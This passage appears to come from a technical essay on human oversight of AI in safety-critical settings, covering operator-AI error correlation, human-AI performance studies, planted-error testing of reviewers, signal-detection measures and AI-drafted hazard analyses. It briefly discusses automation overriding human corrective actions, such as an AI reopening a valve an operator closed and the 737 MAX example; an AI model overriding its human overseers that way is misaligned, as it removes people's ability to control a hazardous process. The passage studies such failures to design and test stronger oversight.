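Radpour accepts that the benefit depends on people acting on the AI's warnings, but treats false alarms as only an inconvenience, when they also reduce the benefit. If the alert person acts on only half of the AI's correct warnings because so many others were false, the pair misses 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 13 per cent of hazards instead of 6 per cent, even if their errors are independent. To get the benefit Radpour describes, a company should have the person judge first, keep false alarms rare enough that people take the AI's warnings seriously, and measure how correlated their errors are instead of assuming that machines and people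 fail differently.

### When both can act and disagree

A rule such as "stop if either objects" combines two opinions, but if the operator and the AI can both move the valve, they may also undo each other's actions. Wen, whose work on human-AI conflict raised this problem for safeguard calculations, proposes measuring the distance between their estimates. If the AI estimates the level at 10 metres and the operator reads 14 metres from the second gauge, the distance is 4 metres. Wen assumes that the probability and severity of a conflict both rise with this distance, and multiplies them to get a risk.

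The measure could work as a warning that something is wrong, but the designer would first have to fix a scale. Wen's severity formula, *e*^*d* − 1 (where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718), gives 54 for a distance of 4 metres but more than 10^173 for the same distance in centimetres. A distance of zero would not show that all is well, since both parties may be reading the same stuck gauge.

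When the person and the AI disagree, there must be a way to decide which of them prevails. Wen argues that the AI should not outrank the person, because it makes no judgement about the value of human life. A companion paper by Wen uses the 737 MAX crashes as its example of automation overriding pilots' corrective actions as if they were errors. But a person who always prevails can also cause a disaster, by mistake or sabotage. Wen therefore suggests referring the conflict to another person who is not involved in it. At the terminal, an overflow is 15 minutes away and the response takes 11, so there is no time to ask a supervisor whether to stop a transfer, though a supervisor could sensibly decide when to restart it.

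Aviation rules settle one such conflict in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate in the seconds available. An airborne collision avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow that advice immediately, even if air traffic control instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO (2022), the United Nations aviation agency, cites the matching rule that controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance.

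*Meaningful human control (2021)* states more generally that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. An operator who must answer for an overflow therefore needs to be able to close the valve and keep it closed. An AI that cannot tell a stuck gauge from a steady level should not have the authority to reopen the valve. A workable rule for the terminal is that either the operator or the AI may close the valve, but only the operator may reopen it, and only after checking the second gauge. This rule would cause needless stops.

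### The competence shadow

So far, the person and the AI have each answered a yes-or-no question. An engineer looking for hazards has to produce a list, and the worst error is to omit a hazard. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models four ways of dividing this work between people and an AI. The title refers to the hazards that people no longer think of because they have seen the AI's analysis.

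Siddique measures quality as the share of all safety-critical issues that end up on the final list. A person working alone finds 85 per cent and the AI finds 65 per cent. If the AI goes first, the reviewer can add only issues from the 35 per cent that the AI missed. Without any shadow, the reviewer would find 85 per cent of those, bringing the total to 95 per cent.

Four effects then reduce the reviewer's ability to find missing issues, each multiplying what the others leave:

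- The AI's categories limit what the reviewer thinks of (× 0.8).
- The reviewer spends most of the time verifying what is on the list, leaving 30 per cent for looking beyond it (× 0.3).
- The reviewer doubts and drops some findings that the AI did not make (× 0.7).
- Managers shorten the schedule because the AI's draft took minutes (× 0.6).

The product is 0.10, so the reviewer finds 0.10 × 0.85, or 8.6 per cent, of what the AI missed. The total is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68, or 68 per cent. In this model, an engineer reviewing the AI's list produces a worse analysis than the same engineer working without AI.

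In the independent structure, analysts and the AI work separately and a lead analyst merges their lists. Siddique's formula is

quality = 1 − *ρs* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)^*k*(1 − *a*),

where *h* and *a* are the shares that a person and the AI find alone, *k* is the number of analysts, *ρ* is a correlation set at 0.3, and *s* is the chance of a shared blind spot, set at 0.4. With three analysts this gives 88 per cent.

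In tool augmentation, people do all the safety reasoning and the AI handles formatting and cross-references. The only loss comes from misclassifying some reasoning as clerical work. Siddique puts this loss at 1.5 per cent, so the total is 0.85 × 0.985 = 84 per cent. In the last structure, the person finishes an analysis and then asks the AI to find gaps. The AI's 65 per cent falls by three tenths because the person's list constrains the AI, and the person accepts 70 per cent of its suggestions. The total is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 90 per cent.

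| Structure | Siddique's figure | Analysts assumed | With one analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, person reviews | 68% | 1 | 68% |
| Separate analyses, then merged | 88% | 3 | 84% |
| AI does clerical work only | 84% | 1 | 84% |
| Person first, AI looks for gaps | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| No AI | 85% | 1 | 85% |

The published comparison uses three analysts for independent analysis but only one for serial review. With a single analyst, independent analysis drops to about 84 per cent, slightly below the person alone but still 16 points above serial review. If three people reviewed the AI's list, the serial formula would give 73 per cent, about 15 points below independent analysis with three analysts.

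The 84 per cent also shows a flaw in the formula, because the merged list contains everything the analyst found and so cannot cover less than the analyst's own 85 per cent. The formula lowers the analyst's ability for the shared blind spot in this structure but not in the baseline. The correlation formula used for the terminal avoids this problem. Miss rates of 15 and 35 per cent with *r* = 0.3 give joint misses of about 10 per cent, so one analyst and the AI would find about 90 per cent together. On that calculation, separate analysis does about as well as having the person go first.

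Siddique states that the multipliers are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Serial review matches the unaided engineer only if the reviewer keeps about 67 per cent of the normal ability to find what the AI missed, and Siddique's assumptions leave 10 per cent. Large errors in the multipliers would therefore change the size of the 17-point loss but not the ranking. Most of that loss comes from the attention factor, which assumes that a reviewer who makes 30 per cent of the effort has 30 per cent of the ability. That is probably too harsh, because people usually find the easiest items first.

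A better AI would also change the result. Siddique says serial review matches the engineer working alone when the AI finds 74 per cent of issues, but the paper's formula gives 84 per cent, almost as many as the engineer finds. An assessor should use the higher threshold. Whether current models reach it depends on the kind of analysis.

The 90 per cent figure for putting the person first generously assumes that the person keeps every finding from the first pass. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who answered first often abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. If the person deleted one in 18 of those first-pass findings because the AI had not listed them, the whole gain would disappear. A company can guard against this by requiring a written reason and a second signature before anyone removes a hazard from the first list. None of the four formulas counts false hazards, which take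 up time in every later meeting.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

Most experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together have used office or medical tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

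When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, people were 55 per cent accurate, and the two together were 69 per cent accurate. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together scored 90 per cent. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these are largely results about serial review. They fit the formula for serial review, since a person who is weaker than the AI has few errors to correct and many correct answers that they could wrongly change.

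Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative systems, nearly all of which the earlier comparison had not included. Again, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that this association may have other causes.

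A supplier could therefore truthfully claim that operators do better with its AI than without it, even if the AI would do just as well alone. But a person who lowers average accuracy might still be worth keeping to catch the rare errors that can cause an overflow.

Campagner and colleagues worked out when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the final decision follows their shared answer whenever they agree, the result depends on their disagreements. The person must be right more often than not when the decision sides with them against the AI, and the AI must be right more often than not when the decision sides with it against the person. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the first condition is enough.

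They checked this against seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then decided. In three of the studies, doctor and AI together did better than either alone. In one of the other four, radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated AI, and the study's counts can be used directly in the formula for review. The AI made 306 errors in 1,548 judgements, and the radiologists corrected 203 of them. But they also wrongly overruled 249 of its 1,242 correct answers. Accuracy therefore fell from the AI's 80 per cent to 77, just above the radiologists' unaided 76 per cent.

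The best result came from a study of spinal X-rays, where the doctors were right 79 per cent of the time, the AI 78 per cent, and the final decisions 88 per cent. The doctors' errors and the AI's were almost uncorrelated. It was also the smallest study, with 288 judgements. In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the doctors, which Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap": a strong AI discourages people from overriding it in the few cases where they should. The knee-scan counts don't fit that label well, because those radiologists overrode the AI too often. Counting right and wrong overrides is more useful to an assessor than asking whether reviewers override too much or too little.

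### Breast screening, with AI in two arrangements

Few engineering trials have measured how well a person and an AI perform together on rare events, but breast screening is a close comparison. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer at each screening round, trained readers examine the mammograms, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they miss.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

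| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all those known later | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI-supported arrangement found more cancers without more false alarms. The ratio for cancers diagnosed between screenings was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be chance, but the result was enough to show that the new arrangement was not materially worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

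This trial is a serious counterexample to the idea that showing people an AI's output makes their work worse. It randomised whole arrangements under real conditions, which makes it much stronger evidence than Siddique's assumed multipliers. However, it combined escalation with serial review, so their separate effects are unknown. It had no AI-only group, so it does not show that the radiologists improved on the AI. The AI also allocated the radiologists' time, which a terminal with one operator cannot copy.

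*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to a true parallel one. Two radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's score. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, the case went to a conference of radiologists. The two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI found ten more. As at the terminal, there was a trade-off. The number of cases sent to the conference rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the number of women called back for further tests rose from 689 to 838. That is about 86 more case discussions and 15 more recalls for each extra cancer found.

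The study reports that the three readers together found 100 per cent of cancers, but only because it counted no cancer that all three had missed. If their errors were independent, the overlap between their findings would imply only one or two such cancers. Lehnen and colleagues cite earlier figures from the German programme, in which screening found about 70 per cent of cancers. If the two radiologists also found 70 per cent, there were about 150 cancers in all, and all three readers missed 35 of them. The correlation between the radiologists' misses and the AI's would then be about 0.64. Some of the missed cancers would have been invisible or not yet present on the day, the extreme case of a problem that is equally hard for everyone. The estimate is rough, but it shows how two checks can look independent when a study counts only the problems somebody found.

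The rates can also change once a system is in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 stored mammograms from the British health service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The live images differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the AI flagged an image. Changing that threshold affects both misses and false alarms, so a terminal that calculated its joint error rate from the supplier's test data would have to measure that rate again on its own tanks.

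## Testing the human check with planted AI errors

The terminal's owner can use planted errors to learn how often operators press reset when the AI wrongly blames a sensor. A planted error is an AI mistake that a tester deliberately inserts in a trial or in normal work to see whether the person catches it. Planted errors can provide measured miss rates to replace those assumed in the calculations so far, but the results depend heavily on which errors the tester plants, how often, and who faces them.

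### Choosing the errors and the people

The tester begins by listing the AI errors that would cause harm if nobody caught them. At the terminal, the AI might attribute a real rise in level to a faulty sensor, keep showing an old level while the pump runs, or reopen a valve that the operator has closed. The tester must define success for each error before the trial starts, such as "inlet valve fully closed within 15 minutes of the alarm". An operator who says the diagnosis looks odd but still presses reset has not succeeded.

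Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, show that the results of a planted-error test depend heavily on which errors are chosen. They gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, and in others it contained either a defect that made the automated checks fail or a "silent" defect that passed them. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. The share fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so a company that planted only the error that was easiest to catch could make its human check look more reliable than it is.

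The size of an error also affects whether people catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that scores teaching videos, experts spotted 29 per cent of planted errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off. A tester should therefore include subtle errors and report the detection rate for each type separately. The trial also needs plenty of correct outputs to distinguish an operator who can recognise errors from one who rejects everything.

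The test should use the people who will do the job, including the newest operator and the night shift. In the programming trial, the six self-rated beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A supplier's demonstration with its own engineers is therefore poor evidence of how well a customer's staff will catch errors.

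### Planting errors safely

A simulator lets the tester plant dangerous errors and repeat them, but operators who know they are in a test expect errors. If the tester plants errors in live work instead, operators do not know which case is the test, so they behave more naturally. The tester must then make sure that a missed error does no harm.

At the terminal, the tester could put a false diagnosis on the display during a real transfer but leave the gauges, the valve and any automatic trip untouched. A second person would watch the true level and could end the trial at any time. If the operator closed the valve, the site would lose a few minutes of pumping. In the engineering office, the tester would keep a register of the altered relief-valve calculations and block their release, whatever the reviewer decided. Staff in both places should know that the company plants errors, but not when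 it will do so.

### What to record, and what to compare it with

For each trial, the tester records whether the person noticed the error, how long that took, what the person did and whether that action worked. Recording these steps separately shows where the check failed. Some of the programmers ran only generic tests that could not have revealed the defect, while others found evidence of it but misread that evidence.

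Confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 silent-defect tasks they failed. Speed can also be misleading. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for reviewing an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

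The Dagstuhl seminar record by Langer and colleagues recommends comparing the AI's performance with and without oversight. To claim synergy, a company also needs to test the same operators on similar cases without the AI's diagnosis.

These comparisons must use the same proportion of wrong outputs as occurs in real use. Suppose half of the diagnoses in a trial are wrong, and operators accept 20 per cent of the wrong ones and reject 5 per cent of the correct ones. Operator and AI together then err in 12.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the AI alone, which makes oversight look very effective. If the AI's diagnosis is wrong in only one real alarm in ten, the same rates give 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 6.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the AI alone. If operators working without the AI err in 6 per cent of cases, showing them the diagnosis slightly increases errors.

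### Ability and willingness to override

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to intervene. The result depends on the overseer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and on their willingness to override, meaning how much evidence they want first. A count of caught errors reflects both, so it can't separate one from the other.

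The usual measure of ability is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong outputs overridden) − *z*(share of correct outputs overridden).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the centre of the bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent, 1.64 for 95 per cent, −0.84 for 20 per cent and −1.64 for 5 per cent. Suppose five operators each judge 100 wrong diagnoses and 100 correct ones.

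| Operator | Wrong diagnoses overridden | Correct diagnoses overridden | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Cautious | 95% | 50% | 1.64 |
| Trusting | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |
| Skilled | 95% | 20% | 2.49 |
| Indiscriminate | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The cautious and skilled operators catch the same number of errors, but the cautious one also rejects half of the correct diagnoses. The indiscriminate operator catches as many errors as the balanced one but cannot tell right diagnoses from wrong ones at all. The cautious and trusting operators have equal ability as measured by *d′* and differ only in how willing they are to reject a diagnosis. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 44 per cent of all planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1.

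This distinction affects what the company should do next. Instructions can change willingness, and a fuel terminal manager may reasonably want trusting operators to become more cautious. Improving ability may take a clearer display, another gauge or more training, since instructions are less likely to help with that.

*d′* has a known flaw. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 airport screeners worked normally and then under instructions to reject bags more readily. Their *d′* fell, although the instruction presumably did not make them worse at recognising weapons. A likely reason is that some weapons are much harder to see than others, which breaks the formula's assumption that harmless and dangerous bags vary equally. The researchers recommend also calculating

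*d*ₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(hits) − *s* × *z*(false alarms)],

with *s* = 0.5 for X-ray inspection. On that measure the cautious operator scores 2.08 and the trusting one only 1.04, so they no longer look equally able. The right value of *s* for operators who check an AI's diagnoses is unknown. The tester should therefore publish both override rates and be wary of ranking people whose false-alarm rates differ widely.

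### How many trials are enough

If an operator misses a share *p* of planted errors, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, the chance of no misses in 29 trials is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. Twenty-nine trials without a miss therefore support a miss rate below 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To support a rate below 1 per cent at the same confidence, the tester needs 299 trials without a miss, and each miss raises the number of trials needed.

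| Miss rate to rule out | Trials with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester must choose the number of trials and the permitted misses in advance, because adding trials until the total looks good will eventually pass a poor operator. A very short test, however, will often fail a good one. An operator who misses 4 per cent of errors, close to the earlier estimate for the terminal with a correct display, has only about a 30 per cent chance of completing 29 trials without a miss. Allowing two misses in 61 trials raises the chance of passing to about 56 per cent.

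A claim of 0.01 for an operator is hard to support by testing because few sites could stage 299 convincing failures. Staging 29 is feasible, but the calculation assumes independent trials, and repeated trials on one person are not independent. Suppose one operator in five always accepts a diagnosis of sensor fault and the other four never do. The site's miss rate is 20 per cent, but a tester who picked one operator at random and ran 29 trials would see no misses four times out of five.

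Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. With ten operators, 30 trials each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77. A clean result then supports a miss rate below roughly 4 per cent, not 1 per cent. The correction is approximate, and a trial with no misses provides no estimate of *r*, so the tester has to assume one.

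People also learn from being tested. The programmers fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first solutions performed. An operator's first planted error is therefore the best guide to how they would handle a real failure, but it provides only one result per operator. If a terminal has eight operators and all of them catch their first planted error, the result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 31 per cent. A company with several similar terminals could get a more precise estimate by pooling their operators' first trials.

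### Why frequent errors are easier to catch

Planting many errors gives a tester results quickly, but it also makes people more alert than they are in normal work. In baggage screening experiments, people find a smaller share of weapons when 2 per cent of bags contain one than when 50 per cent do. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that this is mainly because people become less willing to report a weapon. When threats are rare, they also raise fewer false alarms and clear harmless bags faster.

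*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in people looking for cancerous blood cells. When 10 per cent of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51 per cent of those cells on average. A majority vote among seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them had the same bias.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. Throughout the experiment, 20 per cent of the images to be labelled showed a cancerous cell. The platform mixed in other images with known answers and told users whether they had judged those correctly. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images from 20 to 50 per cent, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the images to be labelled but raised more false alarms. Planted cases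 therefore change the performance they are meant to measure. If a company plants errors for a month to pass an audit and then stops, it has measured its human check under conditions that no longer apply.

The alertness may also fade quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had seen an agent's code visibly fail fixed a silent defect in the very next task in 12 of 24 cases, but in one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups are small and the tasks differed, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty.

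Planting errors at a realistic rate solves this problem but takes time. If the engineering office alters one relief-valve calculation in 100, it needs 2,900 calculations to get 29 trials. At 20 an hour, that is 145 hours of output, which is manageable. The terminal has only 100 transfers a year, so at the same rate it would need 29 years. It therefore has to get most of its evidence from a simulator and treat the result as optimistic. A few unannounced live trials can show whether operators do noticeably worse when they are not expecting a test.

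### The Ohio State study

A study by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University is a good model for such a test. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and described it for a wider audience in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to each review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Participants did well if they reported high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others.

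Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes marking relevant data, and with both the prediction and the notes. The predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading, and the researchers reported the results separately instead of averaging them.

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages describe how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. A loss of 100 per cent means no separation at all, and a larger loss means that participants were more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

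An average could have hidden the harm, as in Skitka's experiment. If nine in ten predictions were of the best kind and one in ten was of the worst, the average gain would still be about 43 per cent, using the midpoint of each range.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants' performance collapsed when the AI's prediction was wrong, even when the explanatory data did not support that prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed everything else. Participants had handled some of these cases easily without AI.

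The study is a limited guide to other workplaces because nearly all the participants were students, and they reviewed recorded cases instead of caring for patients. But its design would suit other workplaces well. The terminal could test operators on the same recorded level trends with a correct diagnosis, a vague one, a wrong one and none. The test would also need cases in which the sensor really was faulty, so that rejecting the AI was sometimes a mistake.

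The researchers warn against only patching the failures a test reveals, because no test finds every failure and a patch can introduce new ones. They recommend also helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody anticipated. A terminal that fixed the wording of one false diagnosis should therefore plant a different error in its next test.

### How control rooms and airports do it

The nuclear industry already tests people and equipment together. The NRC's review guidance calls for integrated system validation before a new or heavily modified control room enters service. Operating crews, not the designers, handle a range of normal and abnormal events in a realistic simulator, including instrument failures. The plant sets the pass criteria beforehand and measures both the crew's performance and factors that help explain it, such as workload.

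This is much closer to the real job than a student experiment, and it can expose the failures that matter for AI, such as the valve indicator that misled the Halden crews. The weakness of a validation is its small number of trials. Five crews that each handle three relevant events give 15 results, and even 15 successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 18 per cent. The crews also know that something is about to go wrong. A validation is therefore better at finding design faults than at establishing a low failure rate. It also usually comes late, when changes to the room are expensive.

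Airports test baggage screeners during live work with software that projects recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs onto images of real luggage. The screener has to spot these planted threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, say the purposes are to make threats less rare, give screeners regular feedback, and find those who perform poorly. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work.

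Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88 per cent of the false images, but that does not mean they would catch 88 per cent of real weapons. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 of the images. The ratings implied that 34 per cent of the airport's false images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those that showed it in a bag.

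Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. The researchers conclude that the method still works because two-thirds of the images seemed realistic, but the evidence that it changes behaviour is stronger than the evidence that the hit rate measures security. Epping and colleagues' field experiment supports the view that people miss less when they see extra positive cases and get feedback. Whoever plants AI errors can check for the same problem by asking operators after each trial whether the error looked artificial, then comparing the catch rates for convincing and unconvincing errors.

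### Why an override log proves little

Companies often prefer to use data they already have, such as a log of how often reviewers override the AI. But a log could show 99 per cent agreement in very different situations. Suppose the AI in the engineering office has produced 10,000 calculations.

| AI and reviewer | Wrong calculations | Overrides | Wrong calculations corrected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
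| Good AI, perfect reviewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| Good AI, reviewer who overrides at random | 100 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Worse AI, inattentive reviewer | 500 | 100 | 80 | 99% |

The log is identical in all three cases, so no one could tell from it that the reviewer in the last row left 420 wrong calculations in place and wrongly overrode 20 correct ones. A falling override rate is equally ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

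Telling these cases apart requires knowing which calculations were wrong. One way to find out is to plant the errors. Another is to have a second engineer redo a random sample of accepted calculations without seeing the AI's answers. If 1 per cent of accepted calculations are wrong, the engineer must redo 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, so this method works best where errors are fairly common.

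Activity logs are not much better at identifying successful reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues compared participants who fixed silent defects with those who missed them, and neither typing rate nor cursor movement distinguished the groups. Those who succeeded spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, so requiring a minimum reading time would not necessarily improve detection. Gaze and heart-rate data did not reliably identify successful reviewers either.

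A log is still useful for spotting impossibly fast checks. If an engineer approved a calculation in 20 seconds when a proper check takes 12 minutes, no trial with planted errors is needed to show that the check was inadequate.

### Checklist or experiment?

A company could avoid this work by having an auditor fill in a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act.

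| | Checklist | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The required features, training and procedures exist | How well overseers detect errors and intervene in the conditions tested |
| Who does it | An internal or external auditor | People with experience of user studies, for example from psychology or human-computer interaction |
| What it costs | Little, once somebody has written good items | Planning, running and analysing a study, and often several studies |
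| Main weakness | Can assume that oversight works without showing it | May not apply to another site or a later version of the AI |

A checklist might confirm that the operator has a stop button, has received training and knows that people tend to trust AI too much. Writing a complete list is difficult because an auditor could always add items about working hours, skills or the layout of the job. Langer and colleagues warn that without definite standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can usually justify its choice after the fact. Small firms have the hardest time because they may lack the staff to work out what the law requires.

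Experiments give direct evidence but require money and expertise. AI Frontiers describes tests of people and AI together as slow and expensive compared with automated tests of the AI alone. The Ohio State team is developing software and a simpler form of analysis to reduce this burden. Most of the team's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, so a useful test does not have to be as large as the nursing study.

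Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. That rule would miss cases where the checklist gives a clear but wrong answer. Skitka's students would have passed an item on awareness of automation errors, yet a warning did not protect them. It would be better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much the company relies on the person. If the terminal has an independent automatic trip and claims no credit for the operator, a checklist and a few drills may be enough. If the owner's calculation multiplies the risk by 0.1 because an operator is watching, the owner should have trial results to support that figure.

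### When a result expires

A trial result is specific to the people, system and conditions tested. Langer and colleagues leave open how often a company should repeat its tests, and whether an AI update or a change of staff should prompt a new one. For a safeguard that prevents overflows, either change should prompt at least a small test.

An AI update can change which errors occur and how convincing they look. If the new version displays "sensor fault, 98% confident" where the old one displayed "possible sensor fault", operators may accept more wrong diagnoses even though the controller works as before. An update that makes the AI more accurate also calls for a retest, because rarer errors are harder to catch and operators will have less practice at catching them. The tester should plant the kinds of errors the new version makes, since the old set may no longer resemble them.

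New staff matter because individuals differ so much. If the company replaces two of its eight operators, the earlier result no longer covers a quarter of the team. The company can test newcomers before they work alone, which also provides more first trials.

A change in workload can invalidate a test result even if the staff and software stay the same. An operator who caught every planted error while supervising one tank may miss them after the company adds a second tank or has the control room book road tankers as well. The test record should therefore state the software version, the wording of the display, who took part, what other work they had and how often errors appeared, so that a later assessor can see whether any of these has changed.

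Trial results can also become outdated when nothing appears to change. After watching the AI succeed for three years since the last trial, operators may check less than they did then, and only another planted error will show it. If the terminal ran an unannounced trial for each of its eight operators every year, the eight results would be too few to establish a new miss rate. But if three of the operators pressed reset, the owner could no longer rely on the old rate.

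## Reviewing designs, code and hazard analyses made by AI

A terminal operator who wrongly presses reset finds out within 15 minutes. An engineer who signs an AI-drafted calculation may have days to check it, but may not learn of a mistake for years, because a relief valve that is too small looks like any other valve until the pressure rises. Even with review, the engineering office in the earlier example issued about 90 wrong calculations a year. If each one led to the installation of a wrongly sized valve and nobody noticed for ten years, about 900 of these valves would be in service.

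The mistake may also be an omission. An engineer can find a wrong valve size by recalculating it, but a hazard list that leaves out a stuck level gauge has no wrong entry to find. If the hazard isn't listed, nobody specifies an alarm with its own sensor, and the terminal starts up with the same weakness as Buncefield. Reviewers also get no feedback on the omissions they miss, so one who misses half of them can still have no errors on record.

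### How engineers look for hazards

A fault tree starts with an accident, such as an overflow, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a plant's drawings and asks what would happen if each flow, level or pressure departed from its intended value. Elhosary and Moselhi (2024) trace this method to the chemical industry. In STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), analysts take each command in a control system and ask whether giving it, withholding it or mistiming it could lead to harm.

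The methods find different problems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA grew out of the view that most accidents in software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions, not broken components. At the terminal, an analyst using STPA would consider what happens if the AI reopens the inlet valve after the operator has closed it. A fault tree that listed only broken parts would miss the resulting accident.

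### How good the AI's analyses are

The early measurements are now out of date. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 STPA questions about a water heater and classified every word of the responses. They found something correct and useful in 64 per cent of the responses and something wrong in 59 per cent. As they added valves and a heat exchanger to the system, the share of wrong words rose from 11 to 36 per cent. Some responses reached the right conclusion for a wrong reason. For example, ChatGPT correctly answered that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but it also said that the valve has no effect on the temperature, when in fact the inflow cools the tank. A reviewer who checked only the yes or no would have missed this error.

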